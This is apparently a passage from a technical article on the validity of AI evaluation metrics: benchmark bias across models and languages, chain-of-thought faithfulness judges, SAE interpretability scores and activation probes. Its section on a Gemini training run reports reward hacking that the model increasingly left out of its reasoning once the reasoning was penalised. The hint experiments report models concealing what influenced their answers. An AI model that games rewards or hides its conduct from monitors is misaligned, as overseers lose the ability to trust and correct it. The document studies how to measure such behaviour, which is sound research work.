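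BBQ scores can be misleading when used to compare bias across model sizes. One question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model has to keep track of who did what before any age bias matters. If a developer's larger model scores better than its smaller one, better reasoning could explain the whole improvement.

On WMDP, by contrast, models that reason better do worse, because the benchmark counts dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology as a failure and more capable models know more. As with the disclaimers in AA-Omniscience, whether this is a problem depends on the trait being measured. WMDP is a reasonable measure of what a model could help someone do, but it gives little evidence of whether the model would agree to help.

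HarmBench's copyright questions were much less related to safety than its other questions. Stewart and colleagues used a different method and different models, and also found that copyright questions measured a partly separate trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found no reasoning dimension in their eight safety benchmarks, but capability benchmarks, which they didn't include, would have made such a dimension easier to recognize.

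BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a simpler method based only on each model's benchmark average. But all 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that a different mix of benchmarks could produce different dimensions. The method also gives each question the same parameters for every model, so it can show that BBQ depends on reasoning across the whole pool of models, but not whether a particular question works differently for small and large ones.

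### Whether general capability is just size

Researchers could correct safety scores by comparing models with similar parameter counts if general capability were mostly a matter of size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that the general factor in benchmark scores is largely a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of 4,395 open models on 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance, and model size accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor.

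Kearns then built a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities and these affect the scores. Its largest factor explained only 41% of the shared variance, and Kearns concluded that the original general factor was illusory.

However, the new model both included size and replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve. When Kearns tested the curve without size, the largest factor again explained 41%, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the general factor. After Kearns removed the effect of size, the tasks still correlated with one another at 0.48 on average, compared with 0.64 before.

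Some evidence still supports including size. Including it improved the balance between fit and complexity on two standard measures. The structured model also predicted 12 of 19 held-out tasks better than a method based on principal components, but the average improvement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.64).

Size is therefore a useful predictor of capability but a poor substitute for it, so comparing models with the same number of parameters would leave much of the confounding in place. The structured model can't detect drift in individual tasks, because it holds each task's loading and intercept constant across sizes.

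### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) measures general capability on one scale, even for models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, calculates it with the two-parameter formula from IRT, treating each whole benchmark as one item. The software uses benchmark scores to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope (its discrimination). It then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Epoch AI explains that scores from models tested on several of the 41 benchmarks can be used to estimate how difficult those benchmarks are relative to one another.

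For example, suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1.

- Model A took only the old benchmark and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty.
- Model B took both. It scored 88% on the old one, which puts it 20 points above, and 50% on the new one. The new benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the old one.
- Model C took only the new benchmark and scored 73%. It is 10 points above the new benchmark and 30 above the old one, so it leads model A by 20 points.

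Model B plays the same role here as the anchor items in a DIF test. Suppose its developer had trained it heavily on tasks like those in the old benchmark, and it would otherwise have scored 73% on that benchmark. The new benchmark would then be only 10 points harder than the old one, and correcting for model B's specialization would reduce model C's lead over model A from 20 points to 10.

The index therefore assumes that each benchmark has the same difficulty and slope for every model. Many models link the benchmarks, so one specialized model has little effect, but a specialization shared by many linking models could distort the scale. The method depends heavily on these links. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19% of the possible combinations.

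Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's capabilities, and their results include some exceptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. These patterns may be DIF, with the benchmarks harder for some developers' models than for others. They could also arise because some scores come from outside sources that didn't test every model with the same software setup.

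The effect of such an exception depends on the slope. If a model scores 60% where the formula predicts 50%, an estimate of its capability from that benchmark alone is about 5 points too high when the slope is 0.08, and 2 points too high when it is 0.21. The model's other benchmark scores reduce the effect on its overall ECI, especially if there are many of them. The formula predicted scores on most benchmarks fairly well, explaining on average 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

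A more direct check would be to estimate each benchmark's difficulty separately for each developer with enough scores, then measure how much the index changes. If the changes are smaller than the gaps between leading models, the assumption has little effect on rankings.

### Model families on MMLU

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* comes much closer to testing such an assumption for model families. It uses 1,000 open-weight models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set. The models range from 3.2 million to over 180 billion parameters and include the Llama, Mixtral, Solar and Yi families.

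The researchers sorted the models into ten ability bands and compared each of three families with 319 Llama models, using the Mantel-Haenszel method. They counted an item as having DIF if it fell into class B (moderate) or C (large).

| Family compared with Llama | Items in class B or C |
|---|---|
| Solar | 44.9% |
| Mixtral | 42.9% |
| Yi | 30.2% |

The rates were about 7 percentage points higher for questions in science, technology, engineering and math (STEM) than for other questions. This difference remained when the researchers rematched models using only the 4,714 items in class A for every family.

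The high rates probably don't mean that almost half of MMLU is unfair to some families. The 1,000 models come from only 50 combinations of family and size, an average of about 20 models each, and many are fine-tuned versions of the same original model. If the original happened to learn a particular fact, most of its fine-tuned versions will retain it, and the test can flag that question even if the two families learned facts equally well overall.

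The difficulty of a question can also change between model generations. The researchers estimated difficulties separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and 606 more recent ones, such as Llama 3 and Qwen2. The two sets correlated at 0.832, whereas estimation error alone would have limited the correlation to about 0.967. Correcting for that error gives a correlation of 0.86 (0.832/0.967). Its square is 0.74, so about a quarter of the variation in difficulty isn't shared between the generations.

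Some recent models may have seen MMLU questions during training, which would make those questions easier for them. The recent models are also more capable, so this comparison can't separate the effects of age, size and training data.

### How much the flagged questions matter

The effect of DIF on total scores depends mostly on whether it consistently favors one family. Suppose 40% of MMLU's questions each have a gap of 15 percentage points between equally able families, about the smallest gap that counts as class C for a question of medium difficulty. If all of them favor the same family, its average score will be 6 points too high. If each question is equally likely to favor either family, the gaps will almost cancel out, typically leaving a difference of about 0.08 points.

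The study doesn't report which family each flagged item favored. Even that information wouldn't establish whether the DIF was one-sided, because the study matched models on ability estimates from the same test, which can make one-sided DIF look balanced.

DIF in random directions matters more on short tests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items can recover a model's score on several safety benchmarks. If four of ten items had gaps of 15 points in random directions, the average would typically be off by 3 points.

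The same MMLU study found that ability on STEM questions differed from ability on the rest, but only very slightly for most language models. The study fitted a statistical model with a separate ability for each group of questions, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965. A simpler calculation from question sets of equal length gave 0.977. Separate abilities improved the prediction of held-out answers by only 244 units of log-likelihood over about 704,000 answers, or roughly 0.0003 per answer.

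However, a high correlation can't rule out that both sets of questions are biased toward the same family. The correlation also depends on how much the models vary in ability. Ability varies enormously in a pool that ranges from a few million to 180 billion parameters, so the gaps between STEM and non-STEM ability look small by comparison. If the models' overall ability varied only a third as much, gaps of the same size would lower the correlation from 0.965 to about 0.72. Choosing between the five best models is closer to this narrower case.

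Some models have unusual profiles. The gap between standardized STEM and non-STEM abilities had a standard deviation of 0.19, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 higher than its ability on the other questions. Of the 50 models with the best overall scores, 39 were also in the top 50 for STEM alone. The researchers treat the loss of the other 11 (22%) as a practical drawback of relying on the total. It is weak evidence that STEM is special, because random sets of questions the same size as the STEM set displaced 14% of the top 50 on average, and random sets of 19 whole subjects displaced 22%.

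Their main analysis tested whether the same features make questions hard in both domains. They measured nine features of each question's text, such as sentence complexity and the share of words that are names. A higher share of names made STEM questions harder but had no effect elsewhere, and this was the only difference that passed their strictest test. A joint test of all nine features gave an extremely small p-value when it treated questions as independent, but 0.06 when the researchers allowed for similarities between questions in the same subject. The nine features explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty, so these results explain little about why families differ.

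### Translated questions

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tests the same models on the same questions in different languages. It covers 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school math problems, in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 Global MMLU questions in seven languages. All the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

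The researchers estimated item difficulties for each language and compared them with the English ones. They used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction to the rest.

| Test | Items with DIF relative to English | Range across languages | Average size of the difficulty shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 48.3% | 34% to 63% | 1.14 |
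| Global MMLU | 31.8% | 21% to 69% | 1.50 |

The shifts are in log-odds, so a shift of 1.14 changes a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%. On Global MMLU, 69% of items showed DIF in Swahili, compared with 21% to 27% in the other five languages. Without Swahili, the average would fall from 32% to 24%.

The anchors make these rates somewhat uncertain. An item among the easiest or hardest in every language has little room to change rank, so it is more likely to become an anchor. But if nearly every model passes or fails an item, its difficulty is hard to estimate. Errors in the anchors' estimated difficulties in one language would shift all the other items in that language together and could add false flags.

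The DIF test also assumed that all items have the same discrimination. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 2, and translation lowers its discrimination from 1 to 0.5. An average model's log-odds of passing then rise from −2 to −1, and a test that allows only difficulty to differ will count this as a drop in difficulty.

One proposed remedy is to retranslate or remove the flagged items. This would help if the translation is wrong, but an item can also be flagged because an accurate translation contains a word that many models don't know in Swahili. Bilingual readers could check the flagged items to tell some of these cases apart.

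As on MMLU, model rankings were more stable than results on individual items. The researchers selected half of the math problems by their difficulty in one language, then compared models' scores on that half with their scores on the full test in another language. For models that hadn't been used to select the problems, the typical rank correlation was 0.95. Results in English are therefore a good guide to which models will do best at math in German. But a score of 70% in both languages may not reflect the same mathematical ability.

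On Global MMLU, science questions kept their order of difficulty across languages better than other questions did, but STEM questions had the highest rate of DIF, at 45%, compared with 24% for the humanities. Both can be true because an item's difficulty can shift a lot without changing its rank if the difficulties are widely spread. The DIF test also detects shifts more easily when some models pass an item and others fail it than when almost all pass or almost all fail.

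### Why discrimination looked less stable than difficulty

In studies of people, loadings usually pass invariance tests more often than intercepts, as in Wu and colleagues' comparison of countries. The translated benchmarks seem to show the reverse. On MGSM, difficulties (which correspond to intercepts) correlated at 0.48 on average between languages, while discriminations (which correspond to loadings) correlated at only 0.10.

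Much of this contrast could come from the choice of statistic. A correlation measures whether items keep their order, whereas an invariance test measures whether their values are equal. An invented example with three items shows how the two can disagree:

| Item | Difficulty, English | Difficulty, Swahili | Discrimination, English | Discrimination, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
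| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The difficulties correlate at 0.96, although two of them changed by a full unit relative to the other. The discriminations correlate at −1, although none changed by more than about 10%. An invariance test would be more likely to reject equal difficulties than equal discriminations. In the real data, the DIF test rejected equal difficulties for a third to a half of the items, as we would expect from human studies. The researchers didn't test individual discriminations for equality because they had no suitable anchors, so we don't know whether equal difficulties or equal discriminations would have been rejected more often.

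Estimation error could also lower the correlation between discriminations in different languages, because discriminations are hard to estimate from about 100 models. To measure this error on MGSM, the researchers split the models into random halves and estimated the discriminations separately in each. Within the same language, the two halves correlated at 0.61, which suggests a reliability of about 0.76 with all 102 models under the usual formula for doubling the sample. If each item's discrimination were the same in every language, the correlation between languages should also be about 0.76, but it was 0.10. Estimation error therefore explains only a small part of the instability on MGSM.

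A better explanation is that the trait being measured changes. The math problems mostly measure arithmetic in English, but in Telugu they may mostly measure whether a model understands the language. The items that best separate strong from weak models would then be those with difficult wording rather than difficult math. This would be closer to a failure of configural invariance, and retranslating individual items wouldn't fix it.

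Estimation error may matter more on Global MMLU, where each domain has only about 67 questions and the researchers didn't report a similar split. They found that choosing questions by difficulty and discrimination together, rather than by difficulty alone, lowered the typical rank correlation with the full test's model rankings from 1.00 to 0.83 within one language, and from 0.88 to 0.78 between languages. The drop was larger within one language, where no translation was involved, so differences between languages can't be the main reason for it.

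Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar problem in English safety benchmarks. They selected the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half of their models, then re-estimated the discrimination of those items in the other half. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their original discrimination, because exceptional values in a small sample are often partly due to chance. Using priors that discouraged extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Researchers comparing discriminations between two small families of models should therefore first check how much they differ between random halves of the same family.

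## Interpretability scores and the tools that produce them

Two models compared on MMLU answer the same questions, but interpretability metrics usually have no such common items. Two models don't share internal features, so a feature found in one has no obvious counterpart in the other, and an activation probe trained on one doesn't fit the other. An interpretability score also depends on the tools that produce it, such as the texts researchers run through the model and the language model they use as a judge.

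These problems have affected two metrics. Chain-of-thought faithfulness concerns whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Automated interpretability scores measure how well a short description explains an internal feature.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. It is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't observe that process directly, so they measure something related to it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. Most of their experiments used eight sets of multiple-choice questions and one 175-billion-parameter model, which has long been superseded.

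Their early-answering test has four steps.

1. The model writes its reasoning, four sentences on average, and gives an answer.
2. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, starting with none at all, and have the model answer from what is left.
3. They calculate how often each shortened version leads to the same answer as the full reasoning.
4. They plot this rate against the share of the reasoning that was kept and measure the area over the curve (AOC).

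Suppose the answers match 50% of the time with no reasoning, then 60%, 80% and 90% after one, two and three sentences, and 100% with all four. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is 0.76 and the AOC is 0.24. An AOC of 0 would mean that cutting the reasoning never changed the answer.

In a second test, a language model inserts a mistake into one sentence of the written reasoning, and the original model continues from there. One question was what share of a population owns at least four TVs, if 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%, so its answer depended on the written steps. The two tests ranked the eight tasks almost identically.

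Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied. They limited their claims about what the tests can establish, because a model can reach an answer before writing out its reasoning and still describe its reasons accurately.

### Answer preferences and accuracy

The conclusion about size rests on a simpler measure, which is how often a model gives the same answer with and without its reasoning. By this measure, faithfulness rose with size up to 13 billion parameters and then fell. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, argued that it partly measured things other than faithfulness.

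A model can give the same answer with and without its reasoning because it prefers certain answer options. A weak model that picks option A on 90% of questions, whatever its reasoning, will give the same answer both times on at least 81% of them (0.9 × 0.9). The measure counts this as ignoring the reasoning. When Bentham and colleagues corrected for such preferences, the less capable models' unfaithfulness scores fell from high to low. The rise in measured faithfulness up to 13 billion parameters may therefore reflect small models' answer preferences more than their reasoning.

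The other is accuracy. On ARC (Easy), a set of school science questions, Lanham and colleagues' model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning. At least 92% of its answers must have been right both times, so the reasoning could have changed 8% at most. The same calculation gives a ceiling for each task:

| Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Most answers that reasoning could change | AOC, early answering |
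|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 100% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA | 42% | 43% | 100% | 0.26 |
| MMLU | 68% | 71% | 61% | 0.12 |
| HellaSwag | 71% | 66% | 63% | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 59% | 63% | 78% | 0.11 |
| OpenBookQA | 82% | 84% | 34% | 0.07 |
| ARC (Challenge) | 88% | 90% | 22% | 0.05 |
| ARC (Easy) | 96% | 96% | 8% | 0.02 |

Across the eight tasks, the AOC correlates at −0.94 with accuracy without reasoning. These figures come from one model on different tasks, but the same ceiling applies to different models on one task. If a small model is right 50% of the time without reasoning and a large one 95%, reasoning can change many of the small model's answers but few of the large one's.

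Whether this makes the measure unfair depends on the trait being measured. If the trait is reliance on written reasoning, a low score is correct, because the large model didn't need the reasoning. Bentham and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that larger models already hold the relevant knowledge in their weights. If the trait is honesty about reasons, the score is misleading, because a model that already knows the answer to an easy question and explains it accurately will score close to zero. A fairer comparison would use only questions that both models get wrong without reasoning.

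Accuracy may also affect other ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that metric-based detection fails where models answer wrongly.

### Three classifiers, one set of reasoning traces

Much recent work uses hints instead. Researchers ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. If the model switches to B, they treat the case as influenced by the hint and check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which the reasoning does so.

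In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models from nine families. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. By one judge's count, the rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model family and training method predicted them better than size did.

These rates have the same weakness as the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which is that each model's rate covers a different set of questions. Qwen3.5-27B was influenced in 1,308 cases and MiniMax-M2.5 in 554. The rates also depend on which text the researchers search. A keyword search found an acknowledgment in the models' thinking in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answer text in only 28.6%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment in their answers. A more mundane explanation is that answers are shorter and leave out most of the thinking.

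Then there is the judge. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases.

- A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found acknowledgments in 74.4% of them.
- A two-stage pipeline gave 82.6%. It used the same search, then asked three language models to vote on the cases without a match.
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

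The pipeline and the Sonnet judge disagreed most on sycophancy hints, where the prompt attributes the wrong answer to someone the model might want to please. The pipeline found acknowledgments in 97.3% of these cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. They agreed on 56.5% of the cases, but two unrelated classifiers with those rates would agree on 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

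κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

where 1 would be perfect agreement. For hints that reveal the grader's answer, the kappa was 0.42 and the rates differed by only 2.9 points.

Much of the disagreement comes from reasoning that mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the problem and "also" arrives at B. The pipeline counts the mention as an acknowledgment, but the Sonnet judge doesn't, because the text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Young considers both readings defensible. The mention is enough for someone who only needs to know that a hint was present. But the reasoning is suspect as an explanation of the answer, since the model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint.

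### Offsets that differ between models

If one judge gave every model 13 points more than another judge, the rates would differ but the rankings and the gaps between models would not. In the one-factor model, this shifts the intercept by the same amount for every AI model. If the judge instead gave one model 30 extra points and another none, the two would get different scores even if they were equally faithful, which is a failure of scalar invariance.

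Young's figures look much more like the second case. The difference between the pipeline and the Sonnet judge averages 12 points across the 12 models, with a standard deviation of 11. Sampling error would account for only about two points. Three families have two models each in the collection:

| Model | Pipeline | Sonnet judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% | +7.7 |
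| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% | +20.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% | +30.6 |
| QwQ-32B (also Qwen) | 66.5% | 56.3% | +10.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% | +23.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% | −9.1 |

The difference varies so much within families that a separate correction for each developer wouldn't help.

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.67, which rises to 0.93 without these two models. The judges therefore agree fairly well on which models are near the top or the bottom, but which model ranks as the most faithful can depend on the judge.

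The mix of hints could explain part of this, but not all of it. The pipeline's scores were 43 points higher than Sonnet's on sycophancy hints and 9.5 points lower on metadata hints, which hide the suggested answer in information attached to the question. A model influenced mostly by metadata hints would therefore have a negative difference even if each judge treated all models alike. But OLMo-3.1-32B was influenced in 997 cases, and at most 498 of them can involve metadata hints, because each model saw each question once with each type of hint. Even the most extreme mix would give it a difference of about −3 points, and the actual difference was −9.1.

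The two judges may also be measuring different traits. Young takes this view, describing one trait as mentioning the hint and the other as depending on it. A model could then rank high on one trait and low on the other without either judge being biased. Human labels would be needed to distinguish this from a judge misreading some models' phrasing. Either way, the results show that the two rates are not interchangeable. Young makes the same point about DeepSeek-R1, for which an earlier study by Yanda Chen and colleagues reported a rate of only 39% using a different prompt, model version and judge.

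The study's figures for the text-pattern search are inconsistent and need correcting. The rates by hint type imply an overall rate of about 82%, while the rates by model imply the published 74.4%. The figures for the other two classifiers are consistent.

Unstable judgments are also common when language models rate people. In Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska's *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (2026), three language models rated callers in call-center conversations on 213 measures of their emotional and other states. Only 31 measures met the reliability criteria.

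### The same count before and after training

Groups can also be the same model at two points in its training. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. The run didn't contribute to any released model.

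*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features that usually accompany hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model hacked 100 tasks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the 26% rise. Its reasoning would have mentioned 89 of the hacks at the start and 80 at the end.

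| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 | +26% |
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 | −10% |
| Hacks the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

Hacking had increased in this example, but an evaluator who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a small improvement, and one who counted hacking terms would see a large one. The number of terms fell much further, perhaps because the reasoning used fewer of them even when it mentioned a hack.

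In one-factor model terms, the loading changed. Each additional hack added 0.89 to the expected count of mentioned hacks at the start of training and 0.64 at the end. The metric's unit therefore changed during training, so subtracting one count from the other doesn't give the change in hacking.

A comparison run suggests that the penalty caused the drop. When the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training. Evaluators could avoid the problem by measuring hacking from the solutions alone, as long as training doesn't also teach the model to disguise the solutions.

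### Scoring descriptions of internal features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each feature stands for a recognizable concept, such as legal language. There are too many features to inspect by hand, so researchers use language models to describe and score them.

1. They run a collection of texts, called a corpus, through the model and record where a feature is active.
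2. A language model called the explainer reads some of the passages with the highest activity and writes a short description, such as "names of courts".
3. A second language model, the scorer, uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text.
4. They compare the predictions with the feature's real activity.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of doing the last two steps. In *simulation*, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on each token (a word or part of a word), and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In *detection*, the scorer decides which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the scorer judges whether marked tokens within a passage fit the description. *Purity* measures whether the feature's strongest activity occurs only on passages that contain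 the concept.

A feature can score low because it has no clear meaning, because the explainer was given unhelpful passages or wrote a poor description, or because the scorer misinterpreted the description. To find out how much the choice of passages, explainer and scorer matters, van der Ben and colleagues changed one at a time while scoring about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

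They summarized the results with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance in scores is 0.03 between features and 0.01 between repeats for the same feature, the ICC is 0.75. The researchers regard values below 0.50 as poor. The first number in each cell below is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

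| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of example passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

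Rewording a description mostly made little difference to the scores, except in fuzzing. Drawing new example passages from the same corpus changed the scores so much that, for simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw barely predicted its score on the next. A researcher who picks the ten most interpretable features using one draw would probably pick a nearly unrelated ten using another.

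Changing the corpus is a less clear-cut case because some differences in score are expected. A feature for programming syntax, for example, should score differently on GitHub code and on Wikipedia. But the top features also failed to match between the Pile and C4. Both are general collections of text, so differences in content are a much weaker explanation there.

### Pipeline and architecture

Researchers often use these scores to compare SAE architectures. Van der Ben and colleagues found that, for every metric and both models, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did. For simulation on Pythia, the random choice of passages alone accounted for 59% of the variance and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's largest share was 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

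This is a serious problem for anyone selecting individual features, but a smaller one for anyone comparing architectures by their average scores. Errors that vary independently from feature to feature mostly cancel in an average. Over 250 features, the remaining error is about one sixteenth of the typical error for a single feature. Averages were fairly stable in most conditions. For example, the average detection score on Pythia ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora.

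Scoring more features doesn't remove some pipeline effects. The average simulation score on Pythia, for example, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the corpus. Two papers that used different corpora could therefore report scores about 0.14 apart for the same SAE. Using one corpus for every SAE avoids this problem, unless the corpus suits one architecture better than another.

The difference between architectures also depends on the metric. The largest difference on Pythia was 0.44 standard deviations, between the "Matryoshka" and "Standard" designs on simulation, but the same two designs differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing. For other pairs, the architecture that scored higher on one metric didn't always score higher on another.

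These experiments test reliability rather than invariance, and even a perfectly repeatable score could be biased toward one architecture. Van der Ben and colleagues couldn't compare architectures feature by feature, because each SAE has its own dictionary and there is no list of matching features.

### Finding common items

SAEs can learn different features even when the model is the same. Van der Ben and colleagues note that SAEs trained on identical data learn different features if they start from different random values. The training text matters too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a "refusal" feature that researchers found using chat conversations but that failed to generalize when the same model processed ordinary web text. They also cite evidence that SAEs from different models share some broader concepts, so comparison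 across models may still be possible.

One solution is to use human concepts as the items. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this for the image models CLIP and DINOv2 in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They took images that people had labeled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. For each attribute, they searched for a small set of features that were active on images with the attribute and inactive on the rest. They then used pairs of images that differed in one attribute to check whether the matched features responded to the change. They tested every SAE on the same attributes, even though the matching features differed between SAEs.

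A larger dictionary gives the search more chances of a lucky match, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE with random weights, matched in the same way. Suppose a small SAE scores 0.50 and a large one 0.60, while their untrained versions score 0.10 and 0.25. The large SAE has the higher raw score, but after the subtraction the small one scores 0.40 and the large one 0.35.

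In invariance terms, the subtraction removes an intercept that depends on dictionary size. It doesn't ensure equal loadings, because the same improvement in a feature could still raise the score more for one SAE than for another.

Untrained SAEs also provide a test of the metrics themselves, because a useful interpretability metric should give a trained SAE a clearly higher score than an untrained one. Of the metrics that Klotz and colleagues evaluated, only the two they had developed did so reliably. This is a reason for caution about the others, although independent researchers should repeat the comparison, ideally on language models. Larger dictionaries tended to improve one of the two successful metrics, the matching score, but weaken the other, the response to changed attributes, so the best dictionary size depends on which metric a researcher prefers.

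### What a formal test could look like

None of these studies includes a formal invariance test, and such tests seem to be rare for interpretability metrics. One would be fairly practical for faithfulness judges. The examinees could be individual pieces of reasoning (Young has 10,276) instead of whole models. The groups would be the models that wrote the reasoning, and the items would be the judges.

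1. The researchers write down what counts as an acknowledgment, for example that the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer.
2. They draw 300 influenced cases from each model, with a similar mix of hints, and have people label them without knowing which model wrote them.
3. For each judge, they fit the same kind of logistic regression that detects differential item functioning (DIF):

log-odds of "faithful" = β₀ + β₁H + β₂G + β₃(H × G)

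Here H is the human label and G is 0 for one model and 1 for another. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, the judge scores the two models' reasoning the same way. Otherwise, researchers can estimate the judge's errors separately for each model and correct the rates.

For example, suppose that people find acknowledgments in 60% of cases from both model A and model B. The judge detects 95% of A's acknowledgments but only 80% of B's, perhaps because B phrases them less directly. It also wrongly reports an acknowledgment in 10% of the remaining cases from each. The judge's rates are then

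Model A: 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 61%

Model B: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 52%

The nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Correcting B's rate gives (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 60%, as it should.

With 300 cases per model, the difference between the two detection rates would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the test would easily detect a gap of 15 points but could miss one of 5. Twelve models would require 3,600 human labels. A check that needs less labelling is to insert the same sentence, such as "I chose B because the professor suggested it", into reasoning from every model and measure how often each judge detects it. Because the sentence is identical, any difference between models in a judge's detection rate must come from the surrounding text.

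For SAEs, the items could be pairs of texts that differ in one concept, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with nearly the same wording. Researchers would train several SAEs on each of many models. They would use one set of pairs to find the features that match each concept, score those features on another set, and subtract the score of an untrained SAE. If the SAEs from one model family scored 5 points lower on 38 of 40 concepts and 30 points lower on the other two, those two would show DIF.

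The number of underlying models would limit the conclusions, because ten SAEs trained on one model aren't ten independent examinees. The 5-point difference on the other 38 concepts would also remain ambiguous, because the family's features might be less interpretable or its models might spread every concept over more features than the matching procedure can find.

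## Activation probes on new data and new models

Unlike an SAE score, an activation probe's score is compared with a threshold to make a decision, such as whether to flag a message. Both the score and the threshold can stop working on new text or a new model. AUROC, the usual measure of a probe's quality, evaluates the scores but not the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

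### Building a probe and setting its threshold

One of the simplest designs is the difference-of-means probe.

1. Researchers run labeled harmful and harmless texts through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token.
2. They average the activations of each class.
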